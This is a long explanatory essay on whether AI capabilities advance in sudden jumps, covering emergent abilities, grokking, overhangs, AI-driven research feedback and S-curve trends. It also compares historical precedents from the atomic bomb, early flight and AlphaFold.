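Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the jumps in language models come from pass marks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of "emergent" abilities, which large models had and smaller ones lacked, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one arithmetic test, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² calculations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. For Google's LaMDA, the rise began at about 10²³ calculations.

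GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested trying a different architecture. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much computing power. A scenario writer in 2020 who trusted the developers' diagnosis would have left this advance out because it seemed to need an undemonstrated design, even though the scaling form of the no-vaporware rule allowed it.

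*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes sudden jumps to the scoring. Language models write in tokens, or short pieces of text. If a test gives credit only when every token of an answer is right, the score is roughly the per-token accuracy raised to the number of tokens, as in the 50-step task. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, progress became smooth. With more test questions, even the small models scored above zero. Choosing a strict metric also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks.

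Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answers while their scores stayed near zero. But they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would rise. Pass marks also exist outside benchmarks. For example, a program that is 95% correct may not run at all. A smoother measure is useful because it gives warning of a jump. Counting wrong digits would have shown that models were improving at arithmetic before their scores rose.

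*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows that some jumps remain when the metric changes. The researchers trained hundreds of small networks to add long numbers, varying only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that had learned the general method and a group that hadn't, with few in between, and the split remained under a continuous measure. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks got bigger, except that none succeeded below a minimum size. When the researchers reset the last layers of a language model and retrained it 80 times, the results also fell into two groups. A model three times as large succeeded every time.

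When a company trains only one very large model at each size, chance affects whether each model gains a capability. The company may therefore see a sharp jump between two generations when only the odds of gaining that capability have shifted. Gwern offered luck as one explanation for HQU's leap, and these experiments support it, though only in small models.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The same ability appeared abruptly but at different times, on average earlier in larger models. It arrived together with particular attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model uses to predict the next token. Copying those patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump gave it most of the ability early, which is strong evidence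 of a real internal change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checks of this kind, along with changes of metric and prompt, before accepting a claim of emergence.

Some abilities also seem to depend on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that certain abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold. A scenario writer can project the trend in loss but cannot know the threshold for an ability that no model has shown yet.

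### Sudden generalisation during training

Grokking, the effect Gwern used for his story, is a jump within a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of a table of modular division, a kind of arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number. Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered the examples it had seen almost perfectly. It showed little sign of being able to answer the other half for about 100,000 steps, and approached a perfect score on that half only near a million. The effect depends on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in networks that handled images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic.

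A closer parallel to current practice comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created a family of programming puzzles that their starting model failed in all 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it never produced one. The researchers began instead by rewarding partial solutions, then switched to rewarding only complete ones. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then quickly learned to solve nearly all of them. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a simplified mathematical model of training on tasks of mixed lengths predicts long plateaus followed by rapid mastery.

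These leaps are narrow. Sun and colleagues' trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some combinations of them, but still struggled with problems that needed an unconventional kind of solution. In ordinary pretraining, the leaps also come at different times. Li, Fan and Zhou's *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) examined ten snapshots of a seven-billion-parameter model and found delayed generalisation separately in different groups of data. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues' *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found something similar in much smaller models, which handled five grammatical constructions well first in phrases from their training data and only later in new phrases.

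If a model learns a thousand equally important skills, each suddenly but at different times, its overall score rises smoothly because no single skill moves it by more than 0.1%. A broad jump requires either one skill that many others depend on or many skills learned at the same time. In Gwern's story, HQU's concept of itself serves as that one skill. A writer following the scaling form of the rule can include grokking because researchers have demonstrated it repeatedly, but they haven't demonstrated a sudden gain in general ability.

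### Overhangs

An overhang is a stock of something useful that can't be fully used until something else is developed. The term has several meanings in AI. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, the world already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software, so one such system soon becomes many. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* is about training instead. It considers the possibility that someone invents an algorithm good enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) before companies have scaled training runs as far as they could.

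Training can also create an overhang by itself. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that training takes far more computing power than running one copy of the finished model, and that the hardware is free to run many copies once training ends. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token and running takes two. A data centre that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days could therefore generate 60 trillion tokens in the next 90, enough for about 150,000 copies running nonstop at 50 tokens a second each. Hardware is less efficient at generating text than at training, but even a tenth of that figure would be 15,000 copies. The total amount of work the model can do would jump, but benchmark scores would stay the same because each copy is no more capable than the first.

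Improvements can accumulate too. Suppose a company normally makes one improvement a year, each worth 20%. If it holds back five and releases them together, its product becomes 2.5 times better in a single release. By AI Impacts' measure, this isn't a discontinuity, because the product has only caught up with its trend. Nor is the jump that follows the end of a five-year ban on large training runs, unless developers overshoot the earlier trend. Safety researchers would still have to deal with five years of change at once. Accumulated improvements can get ahead of the trend only if they build up in one place while progress continues elsewhere, for instance when a laboratory combines several methods that its rivals have each tried separately.

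Even the strict form of the rule lets a writer fill idle hardware with copies of today's models, and the scaling form allows a burst of larger training runs. The rule excludes only an overhang that depends on an unknown algorithm. The writer can't describe that algorithm, but can calculate from the existing hardware how many systems would follow its discovery.

### Concentrated spending

A government or company can get ahead of a trend by spending far more than anyone has before, as the United States did on uranium and plutonium for the first nuclear weapons. For AI, the size of the jump is easy to estimate if results depend on computing power in a steady way:

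years ahead = ln(how many times larger than the trend) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

If the largest training run triples in size every year, a run ten times larger than the trend is 2.1 years ahead in computing power. If better methods also double the effect of each calculation every year, total progress is sixfold a year, and the same run is only 1.3 years ahead overall. At that rate, nobody can afford the run needed for a ten-year lead, which would be 60 million times larger than expected.

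Spending tends to produce larger gains in skills that few people have tried to improve. Companies already compete hard to improve general-purpose models and have probably used up most of the easy gains there. A laboratory that suddenly directs a large reinforcement-learning effort at a neglected skill may make years of progress, at the old rate, in months, because the old trend reflected how little effort had gone into that skill. Anchored scenarios can represent this cause well, since everything involved already has a price.

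### AI that speeds up AI research

Suppose A is the amount of useful research that AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips, and E is the total research effort that goes into improving them. A simple model of progress is:

growth rate of A = c × E ÷ Aᵇ

Here c is a constant, and b measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If a fixed number of people do all the research, E stays constant and growth slows as A rises. If AI systems do all of it, E rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

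growth rate of A = c × A¹⁻ᵇ

Growth accelerates if b is less than 1. In other words, a doubling of research effort must eventually more than double A. At exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and above 1 it slows even though the researchers keep getting better. The difference is large. If the first doubling of A takes a year in each case, five doublings take:

| b | Doubling times | Time for A to grow 32-fold |
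|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Each 29% shorter than the last | 34 months |
| 1 | Constant | 60 months |
| 1.5 | Each 41% longer than the last | 135 months |

With b at 0.5, the equation makes A infinite after 41 months. A can't actually become infinite, so the equation must break down before then. One likely reason is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and better AI can't increase the number of experiments without limit on a fixed stock of chips. If effort rises only with the square root of A, growth accelerates only if b is below 0.5.

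People may be another bottleneck. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of off-the-shelf agents to make progress in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science, without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written so much that the two researchers expect a full review to take months. If people must still do a tenth of the work on every project, even infinitely fast AI makes research only ten times faster. This limit may be weaker in AI development, where a company can often check an idea by training a model and measuring the result.

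The equation produces a change of slope rather than a jump, but a threshold in what agents can do could still make the loop start abruptly. Agents that almost never finish a 50-step experiment add little to E, but agents that finish most such experiments could raise it greatly within a year or two.

The feedback form of the rule can represent all of this. But b and the strength of the bottlenecks are uncertain, and the values a writer chooses for them largely determine how fast the scenario moves. Two scenarios that follow the same rule and start from the same systems can end differently, one in superintelligence within three years and the other in a slowdown. An anchored scenario is more useful if it states these values, so that readers can disagree with them.

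### A new principle

Unlike the causes above, which extend something that already exists, a new principle removes a limit on the old methods. For example, a program that looks for duplicates in a list of a million items by comparing every item with every other needs about a trillion operations. Sorting the list first reduces this to about 20 million, which is 50,000 times fewer. For a list of ten items the improvement is only about threefold, so the same idea can make a small difference or a very large one, depending on the size of the problem.

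Technologies based on new principles often cause no visible jump because their first versions work badly. If people improve them in public, they start out worse than the existing technology and overtake it at an ordinary pace. A jump happens when even the first working version is far better than what came before, as with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviewed arguments that AGI would be such a case and judged them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

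The no-vaporware rule excludes new principles by definition, although the feedback form lets automated researchers discover one without the scenario describing it. The boundary is blurred because new methods usually build on parts that have already been demonstrated. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only in models trained with about 10²³ calculations or more. Reinforcement learning was also familiar by then. OpenAI combined the two on a large scale in o1, which it previewed in September 2024. A writer in 2022 could have included reasoning models under a loose reading of the rule, but not under a strict one.

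A current example is even less certain. Baherwani and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer, a design without the usual attention mechanism, learned the pattern behind an artificial task ten times better than a standard language-model design, though they point out that this is a single artificial task. A scenario in which this design replaces today's models would use a demonstrated technique but depend on a result that nobody has demonstrated.

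### A smooth trend made of S-curves

Excluding new principles matters even if progress never jumps, because a smooth trend can depend on a regular supply of them. Progress from a single invention typically follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the invention approaches its limit. Suppose each invention multiplies AI ability by 1.3, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.3 in four successive years and then stops contributing, and a new one begins every two years. In any given year, one invention multiplies ability by 1.3 and another by 2.2. Ability therefore grows by a factor of about 2.9 every year, and the resulting exponential curve shows no sign of the separate inventions.

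If the next invention doesn't arrive, annual growth falls to 2.2-fold, then 1.3-fold, and then stops. A writer who extrapolates the trend assumes the invention will arrive, while one who follows the strict or scaling form of the rule would predict a plateau. Neither would predict a jump, which would take an unusually large invention or several at once.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, applied this idea to METR's time horizons, the source of the seven-month doubling in software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Ge and colleagues modelled it as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for trained reasoning:

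horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

The components' effects multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good underlying model. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves first grows exponentially, then more and more slowly as each component saturates, and finally levels off. Keeping the growth rate constant therefore requires new components as the old ones saturate.

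They fitted several curves to the 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. Lower errors are better:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

These numbers are weak evidence for a plateau. Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the data used to fit it, and they acknowledge that the fitting methods differed. The single S-curve was fitted to minimise this same measure, squared error in working time, whereas METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared error in working time also gives nearly all the weight to the latest models, because a 10% error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, while a tenfold error on a two-second horizon is at most 18 seconds.

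The single S-curve reached its midpoint, where growth is fastest, on 6 June 2025. In the two-part model, the base component passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning component was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off. Ge and colleagues presented this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and said progress would plateau unless another breakthrough came.

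The fitted midpoints limit how far the horizon can grow. An S-curve never rises above twice its value at the midpoint, so the single curve allows at most one more doubling of the horizon after June 2025. In the two-part model, each part stays below twice its June 2026 value, so the horizon stays below four times its June 2026 value. At METR's old pace, it would grow fourfold in 14 months, by August 2027.

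Events since July 2026 don't look like a plateau. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how, in September, about ten thousand agents running an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. A computer checked the proof. OpenAI also said the same model had solved more than a hundred other open problems. The proof doesn't directly test the curve, because nobody can convert a theorem into a time horizon, but mathematicians had worked towards the Navier–Stokes result for years.

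The forecast could have failed in two ways. Reasoning may have a higher ceiling than the fit suggested, since the data ended seven months before the fitted midpoint and the lower half of an S-curve gives little indication of where the top will be. Alternatively, a third component may have arrived, such as the coordination of thousands of agents on one problem. The idea of stacked curves would then still hold, but it would be hard to refute, because someone can always credit continued growth to another invention. It makes a testable forecast only if the forecaster lists the components in advance. Ge and colleagues did so, and by counting only two existing techniques they in effect produced a numerical version of an anchored scenario. If a third component did arrive, their forecast fell behind because it left out that invention, and capability could have overtaken it without any single jump.

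## Nuclear weapons, flight and protein folding before they arrived

Anyone can name a missed invention in hindsight, so a fairer test of the no-vaporware rule is to list what people had demonstrated in the years before a jump and work out when a careful writer could first have put the invention in a scenario. Nuclear weapons, aeroplanes and protein structure prediction suit this test because well-informed people in each field wrote down what they expected.

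### Atomic energy before fission

Physicists had a rough idea of the size of the jump decades before the first atomic bomb. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the discussion back to 1902, when the chemist Frederick Soddy pointed out how much energy radioactive atoms give off as they decay. During the First World War, Soddy estimated that a pound of matter held as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite, about 300,000 times its own weight. But nobody could make atoms release this energy faster, and the decay of one atom didn't set off the next.

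H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* is a speculative scenario that described atomic bombs 31 years before they existed. Wells assumed a discovery that no one had yet made. In the novel, scientists learn to make elements radioactive in 1933, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956. The real discovery came within a year of his date, and the real bombs came 11 years earlier than his. Wells modelled his bombs on radioactive decay, so they go on exploding for weeks. Other early speculation about radioactivity did not come true. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether bicycles would soon carry radium lamps, and newspapers later claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world.

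In the two decades before fission, as the forecasts that Badash and colleagues collected show, eminent scientists disagreed completely about whether anyone would ever use atomic energy:

| Year | Scientist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane | It will come, but after travel to the Moon |
| 1933 | Ernest Rutherford | "Moonshine", given present means and knowledge |
| 1933 | Ernest Lawrence | Success is uncertain, but the problem is one of "marksmanship" |
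| 1934 | Albert Einstein | Attempts to release it are fruitless |
| 1934 | Lev Landau | Possible if someone finds a neutron reaction that releases more neutrons |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Scientists will learn to cause explosive chain reactions |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr | The more physicists learn, the remoter it seems |
| 1938 | H. C. Dickinson | Possible in principle but unattainable in practice |

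Rutherford had good reasons for his view. His laboratory split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is a unit of energy used for single particles). But only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. With protons of one million electronvolts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. No plausible improvement in aim or voltage would have closed that gap.

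His dismissal also comes close to stating the no-vaporware rule. Rutherford said that people who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" were talking moonshine, and he was right about those means. In another account of the speech, he added that physicists would probably never get commercially useful energy from the atom. That doesn't follow from the rule. Under the rule, a writer doesn't rely on an undemonstrated technique, which is different from predicting that the technique will never arrive. Rutherford seems to have had doubts about his prediction. In January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them cheaply in large numbers.

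### Szilard's chain reaction

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech and soon thought of a way around the energy problem. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split could cause two more. After 80 doublings, a reaction started with a single neutron would reach more than 10²⁴ atoms, or about half a kilogram of uranium.

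According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Katja Grace's study of Szilard, he predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. He secretly patented the idea in 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who examined the patent on his blog Restricted Data, is less impressed. Szilard didn't know of any element that would work. His main example passed particles back and forth between carbon and beryllium and needed a double neutron, which nobody had observed. Each step led to only one more, so the reaction could not have grown. Wellerstein concludes that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that it would have been reasonable to dismiss it in 1934. A reader objected that the double neutron was hardly an eccentric idea, since Rutherford had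 proposed it in 1920.

These assessments are compatible, because Szilard had the right principle and the wrong mechanism. A scenario based on his patent would have been speculative. After his tests on indium failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same week, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing the paper that reported barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The barium came from uranium nuclei splitting in two, the process now called fission.

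Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934, and almost certainly split it without realising. They thought they had made new elements heavier than uranium. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, calls the eventual discovery of fission "totally unexpected". Yet physicists already had measurements implying that a heavy nucleus would release energy if it broke into two medium-sized ones. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that uranium might be breaking into large pieces, but few people took notice.

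Fission therefore complicates the idea of a demonstrated technique. For more than four years, researchers in several laboratories produced fission and published data that included its products, but they misidentified it. A scenario writer who followed the rule in 1937 would therefore have left it out.

### Six years from fission to the bomb

Once physicists had the right explanation, they moved quickly. Bohr brought news of fission to the United States on 16 January 1939. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the project, reports that four American laboratories had published confirmations by 15 February and that nearly a hundred papers on fission had appeared by early December. Szilard immediately recognised fission as the missing part of his own idea. In a letter from those first weeks, quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *nuclear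 fission*, he wrote that the discovery might lead to large-scale energy production and "unfortunately also perhaps" to atomic bombs.

A bomb still depended on whether fission released spare neutrons. Fermi thought this a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10%. Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Experiments in New York and Paris detected the neutrons in March 1939, meeting the condition Landau had set five years earlier. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how one group of physicists tried that spring to keep work on chain reactions out of the journals. Joliot-Curie refused to hold back his results, and MIRI says his publication led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

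An anchored scenario could have included an atomic bomb from that month, six years and four months before the first test, but this would have been a minority view. Badash and colleagues found that most nuclear physicists in 1939 thought that if anyone built such a weapon, it would be the next generation. The experts disagreed even though they had the same papers. *Statement Of The Problem*, a later chapter of the 1945 account, says that estimates of the smallest workable amount of uranium differed widely in 1940, and that this amount might well have been too large to be practical.

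Five years before the first atomic bomb, two refugee physicists in England showed on paper that one was possible. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) begins with the arguments that seemed to rule it out. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction. Mixing the uranium with water slows the neutrons and makes fission more likely, but each step of the reaction then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. That is so slow that the uranium would blow itself apart with no more force than an ordinary explosive.

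They then considered almost pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up the other 0.7%, where fast neutrons would be enough to sustain a chain reaction. The number of neutrons would grow by a factor of 2.7 every four billionths of a second, about 25,000 times faster than in the slow reaction, so much of the energy would be released before the uranium flew apart. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a sphere of 600 grams could sustain the reaction and that a five-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite. They estimated that 100,000 separation tubes would yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. In a companion note, they warned that the blast from such a bomb would probably cover the centre of a big city.

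The 600-gram estimate was far too low. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, 77 times as much. At 100 grams a day, producing enough for one bomb would take 15 months instead of six days. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nonetheless judges the analysis fundamentally sound. An anchored scenario built on the 1940 analysis would have got the weapon and the physics right but made the factory far too small.

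Frisch and Peierls worked in secret, but they used mostly published physics. Smyth later judged that everything needed for a serious attempt was available in 1940. Fiction writers also saw that uranium could be used in weapons. In Robert Heinlein's 1941 story "Solution Unsatisfactory", the United States ends the war with radioactive dust from uranium research and then struggles to control the new weapon. In March 1944, a year before the bomb was ready, the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline", which describes a uranium-235 bomb. American counter-intelligence agents questioned the editor, who told them the details came from papers published before the war. By then the government had a working reactor and enormous factories, but the public knew of neither, and the research would have seemed to stop to anyone following the journals.

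The jump itself was enormous by weight and doubtful by cost. The AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the first plutonium bomb about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, and more than 3,000 years ahead under other reasonable choices of trend. In 2014 dollars, the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
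|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more plutonium bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine bombs, including development | $111,000 |

The figures for conventional bombs count only the explosive, so they understate the cost. The estimated cost of one more atomic bomb rests on a remark by the pilot of the Nagasaki raid, who told an admiral just before take-off that the weapon cost about $25 million. This evidence is too weak to show whether atomic bombs were a bargain at first. For a city under attack, the bomb's cost mattered less than its weight. Delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken about 2,000 fully loaded B-29 bombers, while an atomic bomb of equivalent power needed only one.

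AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, which helps explain why Soddy could anticipate it. He knew from physics how much energy was available, which he could not have learned from any trend in explosives. He could not tell from physics when that energy would be released, and people who expected it soon because the amount was so large were wrong for 35 years.

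### Flight with known materials

By 1893, ten years before the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal was making regular glides from hillsides. He made about 2,000 before a crash killed him in 1896. That May, Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched an unmanned steam-powered aircraft that flew for about a kilometre. By 1898, five years before Kitty Hawk, inventors had shown that wings could carry a person and that an engine could keep a winged machine in the air. Nobody had combined the two, and Lilienthal's death showed how little control a pilot had.

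The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in 1901 that carrying even one person through the air at will would require a new metal or a new force. In an essay reprinted in 1906, he maintained that "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could not be combined into a practical machine for long flights. One of his arguments was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much.

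The geometry is correct for an exact enlargement of a bird, but a builder doesn't have to make one. A frame of thin struts and wires weighs much less. Lift also rises with the square of speed, so flying 41% faster doubles the load that each square metre can carry. The Wrights used spruce, muslin, wire, bicycle chain and a petrol engine. Newcomb effectively applied the strict form of the no-vaporware rule and got the engineering wrong. A scenario writer who trusted him would have treated the aeroplane as vaporware, much as GPT-3's developers made an advance in language models look as if it needed a new architecture.

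Engines are where an outsider would probably have looked for progress, and the comparison is misleading:

| | Langley's piloted machine | The Wrights' Flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 52 horsepower | 12 horsepower |
| Engine weight | about 208 pounds | about 180 pounds |
| Pounds per horsepower | 4 | 15 |
| Result in late 1903 | Fell into the Potomac River twice | Flew four times on 17 December |

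By 1903 engines were already good enough for flight. Langley's engine produced nearly four times as much power per pound as the Wrights', yet his second attempt failed nine days before they succeeded. The Wrights had a way to control their aircraft and reliable data on wings, which others lacked.

Their early gliders had produced much less lift than they expected. The standard calculation was:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

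The lift coefficient depends on the shape and angle of the wing, and k is a constant for air pressure. Engineers had long used 0.005 for k, but the Wrights found that it was nearer 0.0033, so a wing designed with the old figure would give only two-thirds of the expected lift. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan and tested about 200 miniature wings. By the autumn of 1902 they had used the results to build a glider they could steer reliably, with a movable rudder and wings that twisted. A year before powered flight, they had demonstrated every part except the engine and propellers, and they could calculate how much power they needed.

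Both the inventors of powered flight and the sceptics misjudged when it would arrive. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Two months before their first flight at Kitty Hawk, the *New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need between one million and ten million years to build a flying machine.

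A writer who ignored these forecasts could have put a piloted aeroplane into an anchored scenario in 1896, seven and a half years before the Wrights' first powered flight, because gliders had already carried people and engine-powered models had flown. The remaining step was hard, but it required better measurements and practice rather than a new principle. By 1902 the case was much stronger, but few outsiders knew this because the Wrights hadn't published their wind-tunnel tables.

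### Which jump the aeroplane made

The first powered flight doesn't appear as a jump in speed. The Flyer moved through the air at about 30 miles an hour, and in the same autumn a German electric railcar reached 130. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976, so the first flight is the start of the trend and can't be a jump within it. The records contain just one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, reached 1,132 miles an hour. The previous record was 822, and records had been rising by 16 miles an hour a year, so the gain of 310 miles an hour equaled about 19 years of progress. Records then rose by 129 miles an hour a year until 1965.

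The speed of crossing the Atlantic, by contrast, jumped suddenly. Passenger liners had competed for the fastest crossing since the 1840s, and by 1909 the record was about 26 knots. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland at 106 knots in a modified wartime bomber. AI Impacts calculates that this increase equaled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, both for carrying people and for carrying a military payload.

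An aeroplane had already passed 120 miles an hour in 1913, so the 1919 jump in the Atlantic record didn't come from aeroplanes suddenly becoming four times faster. Their speed couldn't affect the record until they could stay up long enough to cross the ocean, and their endurance had been improving steadily. In July 1914 a German pilot stayed in the air for just over 24 hours, about eight hours longer than Alcock and Brown would need. An American team was preparing a flying boat for an Atlantic attempt that August when the war stopped it.

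Someone who plotted only ship speeds would have had no warning of the jump in 1919, but also following aircraft endurance would have given them about five years' warning. The scaling form of the rule easily allows for this jump if the writer thinks to look at a technology that isn't yet competing. Steam liners improved in small steps while their owners competed for the record, which AI Impacts takes as weak evidence that jumps are more common in measures that attract less effort.

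### The protein-folding contest

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read a chain's sequence cheaply, but measuring its shape may take months or years of laboratory work. Here, the protein-folding problem means predicting the shape from the sequence. How the chain folds is a separate question.

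Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not yet published. Teams receive only the sequences and submit predicted shapes, so nobody can fit a method to the answers. The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and count the percentage of amino acids that fall within four distances of their true positions, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

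GDT = (share within 1 Å + share within 2 Å + share within 4 Å + share within 8 Å) ÷ 4

If a prediction places 60% of a protein's amino acids within one ångström of their measured positions, 80% within two, 95% within four and all of them within eight, it scores about 84. A score of roughly 90 is informally considered comparable to a laboratory measurement.

The hardest targets have no known relative whose shape a team can copy. On those, the leading team's median score was:

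| Contest | Leading median score on the hardest targets |
|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016 | about 40 or lower |
| 2018 | 58.9 (AlphaFold, from Google's AI company DeepMind) |
| 2020 | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) |

AlphaFold 2's median score across all targets was 92.4. John Moult, who helped found the contest, said he had wondered for years whether the field would ever get there. The Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted".

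### What AlphaFold 2 inherited

In 2010, the best methods for proteins whose structures were hard to predict pieced together short fragments of known structures and searched for low-energy arrangements. Evolution offered more promising information. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other more likely to survive. By comparing thousands of related sequences, researchers can find positions that change together and infer that they are close in the folded protein. In 2011, several groups showed that this method could reveal the overall fold of some proteins.

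By 2015 teams were using the method in the contest, and in 2016 a group led by Jinbo Xu greatly improved it with deep neural networks of a kind borrowed from image recognition. The first AlphaFold continued in this direction, predicting distances between pairs of amino acids and then adjusting a model of the chain to match them. In 2018 its nearest rivals used similar methods and scored 52.5 and 52.4, so several teams shared most of that year's gain over 2016.

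For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind rebuilt the system instead of enlarging it. The new program still took in related sequences and learned from the public archive of about 170,000 measured structures, and it also used attention, a mechanism familiar from language models. The main novelty was how these elements worked together. One part of the network repeatedly exchanged information between the related sequences and a table of pairs of amino acids, checking that the distances among any three were consistent. Another part produced the positions of the atoms directly, and the designers trained the whole system on the accuracy of the finished shape. When they tested versions with parts removed, they found that many components contributed and that no single invention was responsible for the result.

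Even a network trained to go from sequence to finished shape had been published before, in 2018, by Mohammed AlQuraishi, then at Harvard, though it was much less accurate than AlphaFold 2. A year before AlphaFold 2, a writer could therefore have found demonstrations of nearly every ingredient, but no evidence that combining them would come close to laboratory accuracy.

The size of the jump depends on where the earlier trend is taken to end. Suppose the best score had been rising by one point a year before 2018, which is a generous estimate. The gain in 2018 would then be about 17 years ahead of schedule, and the gain in 2020 another 26. But between 2016 and 2018 the score rose by about 9.5 points a year. Extending that trend gives about 78 for 2020, nine points below the actual score, which would make AlphaFold 2 only one year early. The targets change from contest to contest, so differences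 of a few points mean little.

Progress was already unusually fast in 2018, when AlQuraishi put it at about twice the usual rate. The shock came in 2020, when the predictions became accurate enough for biologists to use. A writer following the looser forms of the rule could have included near-laboratory accuracy in a scenario as early as December 2018, two years before it arrived. The strict form would have excluded it, because the 2018 system was nowhere near good enough.

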